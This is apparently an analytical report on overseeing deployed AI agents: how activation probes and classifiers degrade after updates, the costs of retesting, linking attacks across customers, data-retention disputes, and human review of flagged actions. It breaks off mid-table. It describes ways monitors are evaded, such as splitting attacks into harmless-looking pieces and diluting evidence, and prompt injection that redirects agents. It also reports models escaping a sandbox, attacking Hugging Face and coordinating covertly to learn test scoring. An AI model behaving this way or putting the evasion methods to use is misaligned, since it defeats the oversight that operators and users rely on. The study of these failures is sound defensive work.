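In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open-weight models, then altered the models without updating the probes. Duan measured the *AUC*, the probability that a probe scores a random example of what it is meant to detect higher than a random example of anything else. Fine-tuning lowered the AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and left about 14% of the probes unusable by Duan's standard. Quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save computing, caused a drop that large in at most 3.3% of cases and left no probe unusable. Probes for personal data were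 the most fragile, which is a problem for a bank that fine-tunes on clients' correspondence.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found much less damage. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to successors that had gone through far more training than a typical customer's fine-tune. The AUC never fell by more than 0.015. The two studies used different models and prompts, and neither explains why their results differ.

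But a probe can keep its AUC and still fail in use. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while a monitor flags an action when its score passes a threshold. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order stays the same but the monitor flags more harmless actions. Tsatsos's probes, for example, flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probe thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with a publicly released successor. In 18 such comparisons, the AUC never moved by more than 0.006, but the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in another. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. Most of the increases came from replacing a raw base model with a chat model, a bigger change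 than most customers' updates. Among four replacements of a chat model by its next version, the rate stayed within a factor of two in two cases, more than doubled in one and fell by more than half in the other.

The drop in detection is more worrying than the rise in false alarms. When one version of Mistral's chat model replaced another, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%. An operator would quickly notice fifteen times as many false alarms, but it would probably welcome a drop in alarms, and nobody would look for the harmful actions that the monitor had begun to miss.

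Repairing a probe after fine-tuning takes fairly little work. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold, which brought the false-positive rate back to its target in all nine comparisons where they report this repair. Duan translated the new model's activations back into the old model's terms, which restored all 111 probes that needed it, but he measured success by AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. When Shire and Kim tried similar translations, the false-positive rate often remained off target by a factor of more than 1.5, so a developer should reset the threshold as well. A developer with thousands of customers' fine-tunes would need a separate threshold for each one, based on harmless examples from that customer's kind of work.

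Monitors that read only text, like auto mode's classifier, do not depend on the model's internal activations. But they can still fail when the text changes, and so can probes, even if the model stays the same. Kramár and colleagues found that one of Google's standard probes for Gemini missed 10% of attacks in short prompts but 88% in very long ones, while their redesigned probe missed only 3% of the long attacks. If the invoice company connects a tool that returns whole contracts instead of single invoices, a monitor may receive inputs unlike any it has been tested on.

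### A better scaffold for the same model

An operator can also make the model more capable without retraining it, by changing the scaffold it runs in. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a test of unfamiliar, game-like environments, at a cost of $26,000, in the organisation's standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The same model scored 99.9% for $19,000 in a scaffold that preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

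The scaffold affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the second scaffold even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That was 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort in the standard scaffold.

These scores come from games rather than sabotage tasks, so they do not measure how much more harm Astra could do. But an operator that tested its protocol in a notes-only scaffold would have tested it against a model that often lost its earlier conclusions. If the operator then switched to preserved reasoning, the same model might complete a plan that it would previously have left unfinished.

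That switch could make the monitor more effective as well as the agent, since stored reasoning is one of the things that let OpenAI stop an API customer's agent. The operator would need to test the new combination to find out which gained more.

Test results should therefore include the exact version of every component involved. Anthropic specifies that Trajectory Labs tested version 2.1.205 of Claude Code and version 0.144.5 of Codex. An operator whose software updates automatically may be running a different version by the time it reads the results.

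### Permissions that grow

Many changes are much smaller than a new scaffold, and users make them in the middle of other work. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an *allow-rule* for the shell, which lets commands that match a pattern run without approval. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

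Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic says 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed everything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Its wording doesn't make clear whether "users" means all users or only those who had written a rule. If it means all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one; if it means only those who had written a rule, about half did.

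Claude Code applies users' rules before it consults the classifier, so a rule allowing every Python command would let the agent run any script unchecked. Auto mode therefore ignores rules that would permit arbitrary code, but they stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. The agent may then be able to run Python with neither a classifier nor a person checking it, and a test of auto mode does not cover what happens after the switch. The June figures date from before auto mode became the default, so fewer sessions may start with checks bypassed now, though not among users who kept an earlier default.

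Companies' control of their agents' permissions does not look much tighter. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* (2026) covers a survey of 202 IT and security leaders. Almost half were very confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents only the access the task required. At least 15% were therefore very confident without limiting access in this way. About 38% reviewed what agents were authorised to do only periodically, and 65% had seen an agent act outside its intended scope. Cequence Security, which commissioned the survey, has an interest in making the problem look large. Its security chief said that many organisations don't have a list of their agents, and without one they cannot tell which agents need retesting after a change.

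### Matching the retest to the change

The operator, or the developer if it runs the scaffold, should record the configuration with each test result. The scaffold can compare that record with the current configuration at the start of every session. If they differ, the scaffold can keep using the old configuration until the retest is complete, or require a person to approve the affected actions.

| Change | What the old test may no longer cover | Retest |
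|---|---|---|
| Model version | How often the model attempts something dangerous, how well it hides it, and all probe thresholds | Full test with planted attacks; reset thresholds on stored harmless examples |
| Fine-tune | The same, plus behaviour unrelated to the training data | Full test in the customer's own formats, plus questions on other subjects; check the probes and reset their thresholds |
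| Instructions | What the monitor should treat as authorised | Short test on the affected tasks; full test if the instructions give the agent new authority |
| Tools | What the agent can reach, and the length and kind of text it reads | Full test if the tool can change anything outside the sandbox; otherwise a short test with typical outputs |
| Permissions | The damage from a missed action | If access widens, full test with attacks that use the new access; if it narrows, check that ordinary work still runs |
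| Memory | What the agent assumes from earlier sessions, including any planted text | Regular short tests on a copy of the current memory |

Memory needs retesting on a schedule because it changes a little in every session, without anyone deciding when. A change to the monitor also calls for a retest, even if it is an improvement, because auto mode's strengthened classifier missed a few attacks that the old one had caught. For a text monitor, the operator can do much of this test by running the new monitor over stored records, without running the agent again. After a change to the model or the scaffold, the operator needs new runs because the old records only show what the old agent did.

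If a developer has 5,000 operators who each make four changes a month, retesting after every change means 20,000 retests a month. Suppose each retest takes 300 runs, enough to rule out a miss rate above about 1% if the monitor misses nothing. The developer would then need six million runs a month. At ten minutes a run, that would keep about 1,370 test agents running continuously. At an illustrative $1 a run, it would cost $6 million a month, or $1,200 per operator.

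Automating the retests would not reduce that bill, but it would save labour. If a person spent an hour setting up each retest and reading the results, the 20,000 retests would need about 125 full-time staff. If software did the routine work and a person looked only at the 5% of retests with a failure or an unclear result, about six would be enough.

Locking settings reduces the number of test runs, because one test can cover many operators. Suppose 4,000 of the 5,000 operators agree to use one of 50 standard configurations, with the model, tools and permissions fixed. If each standard configuration also changes four times a month, the developer needs 60,000 runs a month to test them. The other 1,000 operators still need 1.2 million, so the total falls by 79%, to 1.26 million. If three-quarters of those operators' changes need only a short test of 30 runs instead of 300, the total falls to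 450,000. But a short test without a miss rules out only miss rates above about 10%, so it is too weak for a change that lets an agent move money.

Locking matters even more inside a large company. The six million figure includes only operators' changes, but every employee who can write an allow-rule can create another configuration. At a company the size of Garner Health, which has 550 employees, one such change per person each month would require 165,000 runs a month if every change needed a full test. A locked managed-settings file would avoid nearly all of those runs.

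The standard configurations would still contain different instructions and documents for each operator, and the Gemini results suggest that such differences can matter. To account for this, the developer could test each configuration on material from several of the operators that use it. Retests at $1,200 a month are many times the price of a typical consumer subscription, so a consumer who wants a tested protocol will have to use a configuration the developer has already tested and leave its settings unchanged.

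## Detecting attacks spread across many customers

A developer can retest every operator's configuration and still miss an attack that involves several operators. Suppose a thief forges one invoice for each of ten companies whose agents use the same developer's model. Each invoice names a different supplier, but all ten list the same new bank account. Each company sees one supplier that appears to have changed banks, which is common. Anyone who compared the ten payments would notice that ten unrelated suppliers had moved to the same account. But the companies don't show each other their invoices, and only the developer and the bank that receives the money handle all ten transactions.

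A single user can also split a harmful project into parts that look harmless. Axios quotes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Many security staff ask such questions at work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, Houze's point was that only the combination suggests an attack. When a monitor checks each conversation separately, there is no good reason to flag either one.

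### Many accounts, stolen keys and copies of one model

The right response to a scattered attack depends on who or what is behind it.

| Source of the attack | What an operator sees | What could connect the sessions | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with many accounts | Usually nothing, because the attacker is the operator | Payment details, network addresses, repeated wording | Close all the accounts together |
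| A thief with customers' credentials | Its own key in use, perhaps at odd hours or for unfamiliar work | A break from the customer's usual pattern; similar activity under other customers' keys | Cancel the keys and warn the customers, who are victims |
| Instances of one model acting towards the same end | One odd action by its own agent | The model version, a shared outside website, the same kind of action at many operators | Restrict or pause the model for everyone |

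In the last case, there may be no culprit to find. Copies of a model share the same weights, so a situation that causes bad behaviour in one copy will probably cause it in others, even if they never exchange a message.

Anthropic's November 2025 report describes deliberate misuse of Claude by a group it called GTG-1002, which Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored. The group used Claude against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Each target could see only the attack on its own network. The attackers told Claude that they were doing defensive security tests and gave it the work in small pieces that looked legitimate out of context. Anthropic spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it identified them.

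Later attackers have left even more of the coordination to the model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

Agents can also coordinate without an attacker to direct them. In July 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse*, two unreleased OpenAI models escaped from their sandbox during a test of their hacking ability and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying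 mainly to find out how the test was scored.

That is about 58 messages and files per agent. If the agents had belonged to 1,200 different customers, each customer would have seen one agent use an unfamiliar site a few dozen times. Customers' agents have less reason to coordinate because they work on different tasks, while these agents all faced the same kind of test. But even though OpenAI ran all of these agents itself, it didn't identify them as the likely attackers until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

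### The arithmetic of linking

A developer that can connect sessions can add up evidence too weak to justify a flag in any one of them. Let *L* be the number of times more common a session of a certain kind is in an attack than in honest work. If *n* linked sessions provide independent evidence, then

odds of an attack afterwards = odds beforehand × *L*ⁿ.

Suppose the odds of an attack start at one in a million and each session doubles them, so *L* is 2. One session raises the odds to two in a million, and no developer would suspend a customer on that basis. Ten sessions raise them to about one in a thousand. Twenty sessions multiply them by 2²⁰, or about a million, which makes an attack about as likely as not.

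The same multiplication can produce a confident but wrong answer. In every row of the table below, software that links all twenty sessions and treats them as independent will report even odds.

| What the twenty sessions really are | Correct odds of an attack |
|---|---|
| Independent evidence about one person | About even |
| Fifteen by that person and five by strangers | About 1 in 30 |
| Four groups of five, with one common cause in each group | 16 in a million |
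| Twenty sessions with a single common cause | 2 in a million |

Strangers get into the group when sessions are linked by something people share, such as an office's network address. Grouping can also fail by separating one attacker's sessions. If an attacker's twenty sessions end up in two groups of ten, each group reaches only one in a thousand, and the developer may act on neither.

Common causes are harder to deal with because the links between sessions can all be correct. A firm that tests its clients' security will produce twenty suspicious sessions in a week, all for the same innocent reason. After the first, the other nineteen add almost no evidence. If 500 honest firms do this work, software that treats each session as independent evidence will give every one of them even odds of being an attacker. The developer needs to compare each firm with other security testers, or ask what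 its contract covers.

The software also has to link sessions by something other than how suspicious they look. Among hundreds of millions of sessions, it could always find twenty suspicious ones and multiply their ratios, even if twenty unconnected people had written them. A shared payment card or a stolen key is a much better link because it connects sessions regardless of their content.

Attackers can also dilute the evidence. If someone adds twenty innocuous sessions, each slightly more typical of honest work (an *L* of 0.9), the odds fall from even to about one to eight. Attackers can also work slowly. Twenty sessions at three-day intervals take about two months, so a developer that keeps records for 30 days would never have more than ten or eleven of them at once.

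### The dispute over 30 days of records

Detecting attacks spread across many customers requires records. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention on its most capable models, the "Mythos class". These were Claude Fable 5, which was available to any customer, and Claude Mythos 5, which was limited to approved partners. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and outputs for at least 30 days and then deletes them, unless a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them longer. The rule also applies to customers who reach the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. A company that had zero data retention could stay with older models. Anthropic told API customers that they could instead turn retention on only in the workspaces that used the new models.

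Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives stolen credentials as a reason to store data, in addition to the need to look across many requests. Some of the misuse Anthropic had seen involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers, including an API key that one attacker used for about three weeks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary individually. It also points out that Anthropic argued for storing data "for a meaningful period of time" but did not claim that the period had to be 30 days.

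Regulated customers generally accepted the security argument for data retention, but many could not accept the requirement. Anthropic would have become one more company holding their clients' data, so they would have had to notify those clients and change their contracts. Many must also follow rules about who may read privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and their own staff are already cleared to read them. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that companies such as Microsoft restricted their internal use of the models.

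Anthropic had expected objections. In an August risk report that Axios quotes, it described retention as essential but a real risk to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

OpenAI did not follow. On 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, the pattern-finding system it was testing for customers with zero data retention. The next day, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, appeared to confirm that his company was preparing a very similar system, according to the technology news site The Stack. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September. OpenAI's preview may have hastened that announcement, but it probably didn't inspire the design, since Anthropic had already been working on it with more than 100 customers.

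Anthropic's original rule lasted less than three months for the customers who objected most. Until the replacement was ready, the company let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successors for their own internal business with zero data retention. Its real-time classifiers still checked this traffic, but Anthropic temporarily gave up the stored records it had called essential a few weeks earlier. A developer acting alone evidently finds it hard to keep a safeguard that its largest customers dislike and its main competitor doesn't require.

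### What the two systems let out

With Private Safety Processing, the customer's prompts and outputs stay on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems scan the content in either case. If they find a risk, the customer receives a full alert, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The one exception is images that appear to show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI must report under US law and keeps for manual review.

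A customer that thinks the alert is mistaken can appeal by showing OpenAI the relevant material. A bank would then have to choose between accepting the penalty and disclosing the records it had adopted the system to protect. The Indian Express reported at the time of the preview that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false positives.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards stores the records in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers must still keep the records for 30 days, and that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software to make occasional 15-minute scans. The scans look for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs of stolen credentials. According to Help Net Security, they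 can also detect agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database. Like OpenAI's asynchronous monitor, the scans will usually be too late to stop the first harmful action.

When a scan finds something, the system creates a *Safety Case*, an alert that contains no prompts or responses. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the alert gives the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team then reviews those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, so the arrangement depends on how well the team does this work.

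The team may need its own copy of the transcripts. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the system stores its records in a protected format that the customer's staff cannot read directly. An operator with no other logs could therefore receive an alert listing identifiers and have trouble finding out what happened.

| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
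|---|---|---|
| Who stores the data | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer |
| What leaves the customer | The category and severity of a risk | An alert and monitoring metadata, without prompts or responses |
| Who receives flags | The customer in full; OpenAI in the limited form above | The customer, as a Safety Case; Anthropic also gets an alert |
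| Links between different customers | None announced | None announced |
| Availability by late November 2026 | Rollout began in September | Public beta for eligible customers since 23 November |

There is little evidence about OpenAI's rollout. In August the company was testing the system with early customers and planned to begin the rollout in September. A Russian-language news report, *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), confirms that the rollout began that month but does not give the number of customers who have the system.

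Anthropic's beta covers customers who use Claude directly or through Amazon's or Google's cloud, and support for Microsoft's cloud is due to follow. Exame reports that on Anthropic's own platform, the beta covers requests made through the Messages API, the ordinary interface for programs, but does not automatically cover uploaded files, batch results or sessions in Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted runtime.

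Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Anthropic does not charge for the system, and it expects customers to pay their cloud provider an insignificant amount for storage.

Customers also have to trust that the developer's staff cannot read the records that the software reads. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali of OpenAI, discusses technologies that could let customers check this. *Confidential computing* processes data in a sealed part of the hardware that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read, and *remote attestation* gives an outsider cryptographic proof of which program is running there. OpenAI uses confidential computing in a related product, Private Inference, which would hide prompts from the company even while the model is answering them. It was still in closed alpha testing in November.

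### Linking one customer's records to another's

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has claimed that its system can link events at different customers. Anthropic describes correlating data "across time and accounts", and OpenAI describes bad actors who coordinate across accounts. But one large customer may have thousands of accounts, so both statements could be true even if neither system compares records from different customers.

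Both developers could compare the alerts they receive from many customers, but an alert is raised only when the evidence at one customer is strong enough, and linking is most useful when the evidence is weaker than that. Suppose the twenty sessions from the earlier example take place at ten customers, two at each. The odds of an attack at each customer reach only four in a million. No customer's system raises an alert, so the developer has nothing to compare, although the twenty sessions together would make an attack about as likely as not. The ten forged invoices would also get through, because the account number they share never leaves the ten companies' separate data stores.

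Alerts are more useful for noticing that a model has begun to misbehave everywhere, because the developer only needs to count them. Suppose that customers run 10 million sessions a day and one in 100,000 normally raises a certain kind of alert. The developer receives about 100 a day, give or take ten. If a new version of the model raises that to 160, the developer can notice the change within a day or two. An operator with 10,000 sessions a day would go from one alert every ten days to one about every six, and would probably attribute the difference to chance. The category and severity that OpenAI receives are enough for this kind of count. Anthropic's counts might be less complete, because on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment.

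Developers can still link accounts that don't have these arrangements. OpenAI's system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, to which zero data retention never applied. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic's June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers. One person with fifty consumer accounts is therefore the easiest of the three cases to detect, if something connects the accounts.

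A thief who holds keys from several banks is much harder to detect, and has a reason to prefer keys from customers whose data the developer cannot read. But each bank can now search its own records and find activity by the thief that a check on single requests would probably have missed. If the customer is the attacker, its security team will receive the full alert, while the developer will receive only a category. Limiting both systems to eligible customers should make such cases rare.

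Customers could allow more linking across customers without handing over their records. For instance, the monitoring software could use a secret that it protects to scramble each new bank account number before sending it to the developer. Two scrambled numbers would match only if the originals were the same, so the developer would learn that ten companies were about to pay the same account without learning its number. Sealed hardware could compare the records more fully. Customers who objected to 30 days of storage would have to consent to either method, and neither company has announced such a method.

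### What developers share with one another

An attacker can also split the work between models from different developers. If ten of the twenty sessions use Claude and ten use GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic and OpenAI each see odds of about one in a thousand. The two companies could combine their evidence without exchanging transcripts. Each could send the other its multiplier of 1,024 and something to match the accounts by, such as a scrambled payment detail. Multiplying the starting odds by both multipliers would again give odds of about even.

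Developers are known to share information of a more general kind. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The developers also publish reports on attacks they have stopped. These reports help other companies recognise an attack method but are less useful for finding a particular attacker. Security researchers criticised the GTG-1002 report for leaving out technical indicators, such as network addresses, that others could have looked for in their own logs.

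The new privacy systems also reduce the information developers can share about their most sensitive customers. OpenAI can pass on the category and severity of an alert, but it would have to ask the customer for anything that identified the attacker. Developers of open-weight models often have no sessions to compare, because many users run the models themselves.

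## Deciding who reviews flagged actions

When a monitor flags an action, someone has to decide whether it is dangerous. Suppose a monitor holds the invoice agent's transfer of €18,400 because the supplier's account number is new. The employee who asked for the payment could approve it herself. The company could instead send the flag to its finance or security staff, to the developer, or to an outside firm hired to review flags.

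| Reviewer | Knowledge of the context | Right to see the data | Time | Reason to clear a flag too easily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person at the keyboard | Knows what they asked for, but often not what the agent has read or what a command does | Already has it | Seconds, in the middle of other work | Wants the task finished, and may be the attacker |
| The operator's staff | Know the business, its suppliers and its rules | Usually have it, though some records are open only to certain staff | Minutes or hours, if someone is on duty | Colleagues are waiting, but the company bears any loss |
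| The developer's staff | Know the model and how it behaves elsewhere, but not the customer's business | Depends on the contract; usually none under zero data retention | Very little for each flag | A real alarm may be a fault in the developer's own product |
| An outside firm | Has to learn about both the model and the business | Only what the contract grants | Days or weeks, unless it has staff on call | Wants the client to renew the contract |

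Companies already rely heavily on people to oversee agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, of which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Most products ask the user first because the user is the cheapest reviewer and the quickest to reach.

### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

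Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

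The classifier blocked 937 commands, and testers approved 800 of them. Testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so having a person check everything it allowed would have raised the total blocked to 943, which hardly justifies a prompt at every step. Letting people overrule the classifier could have allowed most of the blocked commands to run, though people might look harder at a prompt that came with a warning. Auto mode and OpenAI's monitor both hand some decisions back to the user, and this result is a good reason to send the most serious ones to somebody else.

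Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so the set-up might have favoured the classifier. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command wiped it. Developers working on their own company's database would probably refuse more often. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The fall from 17% to 5% may also have more than one cause, since people who click through prompts without reading them reach 50 prompts sooner.

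The commands were also plainly dangerous, which probably made them easy for the classifier to catch. It missed 11% of them, compared with 17% of the real overeager actions in Anthropic's March test. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test that used deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a miss rate well above 17%, particularly because auto mode left file edits unchecked.

These objections make the size of the gap uncertain, but they probably don't close it. If developers working on their own code refused three times as often as the testers, they would still stop only about 41% of the dangerous commands, less than half the classifier's rate.

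Anthropic's comparison of flagged customer sessions is weaker evidence. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant a severity of 7 or above, such as deleting rows from a live database. Anthropic found a gap between the two modes at every severity level it tested.

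Nobody assigned these users to a mode at random, and the percentages also depend on how readily the safety systems flagged sessions in each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the percentages would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto mode, even though neither mode was safer. Anthropic gives the percentages without the flag rates, so the comparison is consistent with the experiment but does little to confirm it.

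Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests that they read plans more carefully than commands. It doesn't show that they would recognise a dangerous plan, because many of them probably just wanted the job done differently. An operator could therefore ask the user to approve the plan and leave most of the steps to a classifier. The steps still need checking because planted text can redirect the agent after the user has approved its plan.

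### Prompts that people can judge

People did better in two smaller independent studies. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task.

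Another 44 participants saw only ten prompts because a model had already allowed the other eight actions. They blocked 53.9%, so fewer prompts did not seem to make people more careful, at least in a session of about 11 minutes. A third group of 35 wrote rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting, and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. As Yan points out, an "ask me" rule only postpones the user's decision.

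*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) varied what the reviewer saw. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but planted text leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into the file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor, and nothing in that request looks wrong. Volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary prompt, and 24% when they also saw the original restriction and a statement of what sending the file would do.

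Most of this improvement came from giving people more information. A plain log of the agent's steps reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the further drop to 24% could be due to chance. The fuller prompt increased the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds, and people refused 14% of harmless requests instead of 8%.

| Study and prompt | People | How common unsafe requests were | Unsafe requests stopped |
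|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompt | 1,053 | One in a session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequences shown | 20 | 6 of 12 | 76% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The studies differ in many ways, but people searching for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare. Real users may go weeks without seeing a dangerous prompt, so their detection rate is probably closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

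Most products also show people less than the better prompts in these experiments did. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in real products show only a one-line raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

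Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a product should not treat it as a lasting preference. Their paper, *Let the Agent Do It?*, draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115.

A hijacked agent is especially hard for its own user to notice. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with a compromised agent, and only 8.6% noticed the attack. Technical experts did worse in some scenarios because they trusted how the agent worked and paid too little attention to its output.

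### The operator's staff

If the flag goes to the operator's finance team instead, someone can phone the supplier, and an employee who is stealing cannot approve her own payment. But staff who read flags all day may rely too much on the monitor's verdict or become too tired to read them carefully.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary work.

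In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes if doing so took more work or if they had a favourable view of AI. An operator can reduce both effects by hiding the monitor's score until the reviewer has entered a decision, and by making it as easy to refuse an action as to approve it.

Reviewers also need a record of what the agent did, because the agent's explanation may mislead them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour.

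Security teams are familiar with *alert fatigue* because their software produces far more alarms than they can investigate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, measures it partly by the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. It attributes much of the problem to the rarity of real attacks. People who review agents' flagged actions could likewise face hundreds of false alarms for each real one. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout, but that figure doesn't measure how many real attacks they miss.

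Reviewers may also lose skills over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing automated work erodes the abilities oversight requires. The company with the invoice agent could guard against this by having its reviewers process some invoices themselves each week.

Some operators may not have decided who should review flagged actions. In a Cisco survey of 2,050 IT and engineering staff, reported by Infosecurity Magazine, 38% said their organisation had no clear ownership of AI monitoring. This is weak evidence, because Cisco sells monitoring software and the survey question was about AI monitoring in general, not whether anyone reviews dangerous flags.

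### The developer's staff and outside firms

The developer's staff know the model best and can see whether it has misbehaved elsewhere, but their own company's internal use already produces more flags than they can read. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's internal monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. At that rate, reviewing an incident that produced 5,000 flags would take nearly two years, although the company would presumably assign more people to it. Adding every customer's flags would require thousands more reviewers.

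Developers may also have no right to read the material. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, for instance, the customer's security team reviews flagged transcripts. It makes more sense for the developer's staff to review cases where the model may be at fault, and a sample of other flags from customers who allow it.

An outside firm has less reason than the developer to protect the model's reputation, but it sees only what the companies let it see. When METR (2026) investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, it worked from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, and OpenAI redacted some quantitative details in the report. METR had so much material that it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. An outside firm can investigate a serious incident this way over several weeks, but it cannot decide in ten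 minutes whether to release a payment. For routine flags, it is more useful for testing the people who make those decisions.

### A procedure for reviewing flags

Most flags should therefore go to the operator, which knows the business and bears the loss. The time limits below are illustrative and would depend on the work.

| Tier | Example | First response | Reviewer | Time limit | If nobody answers |
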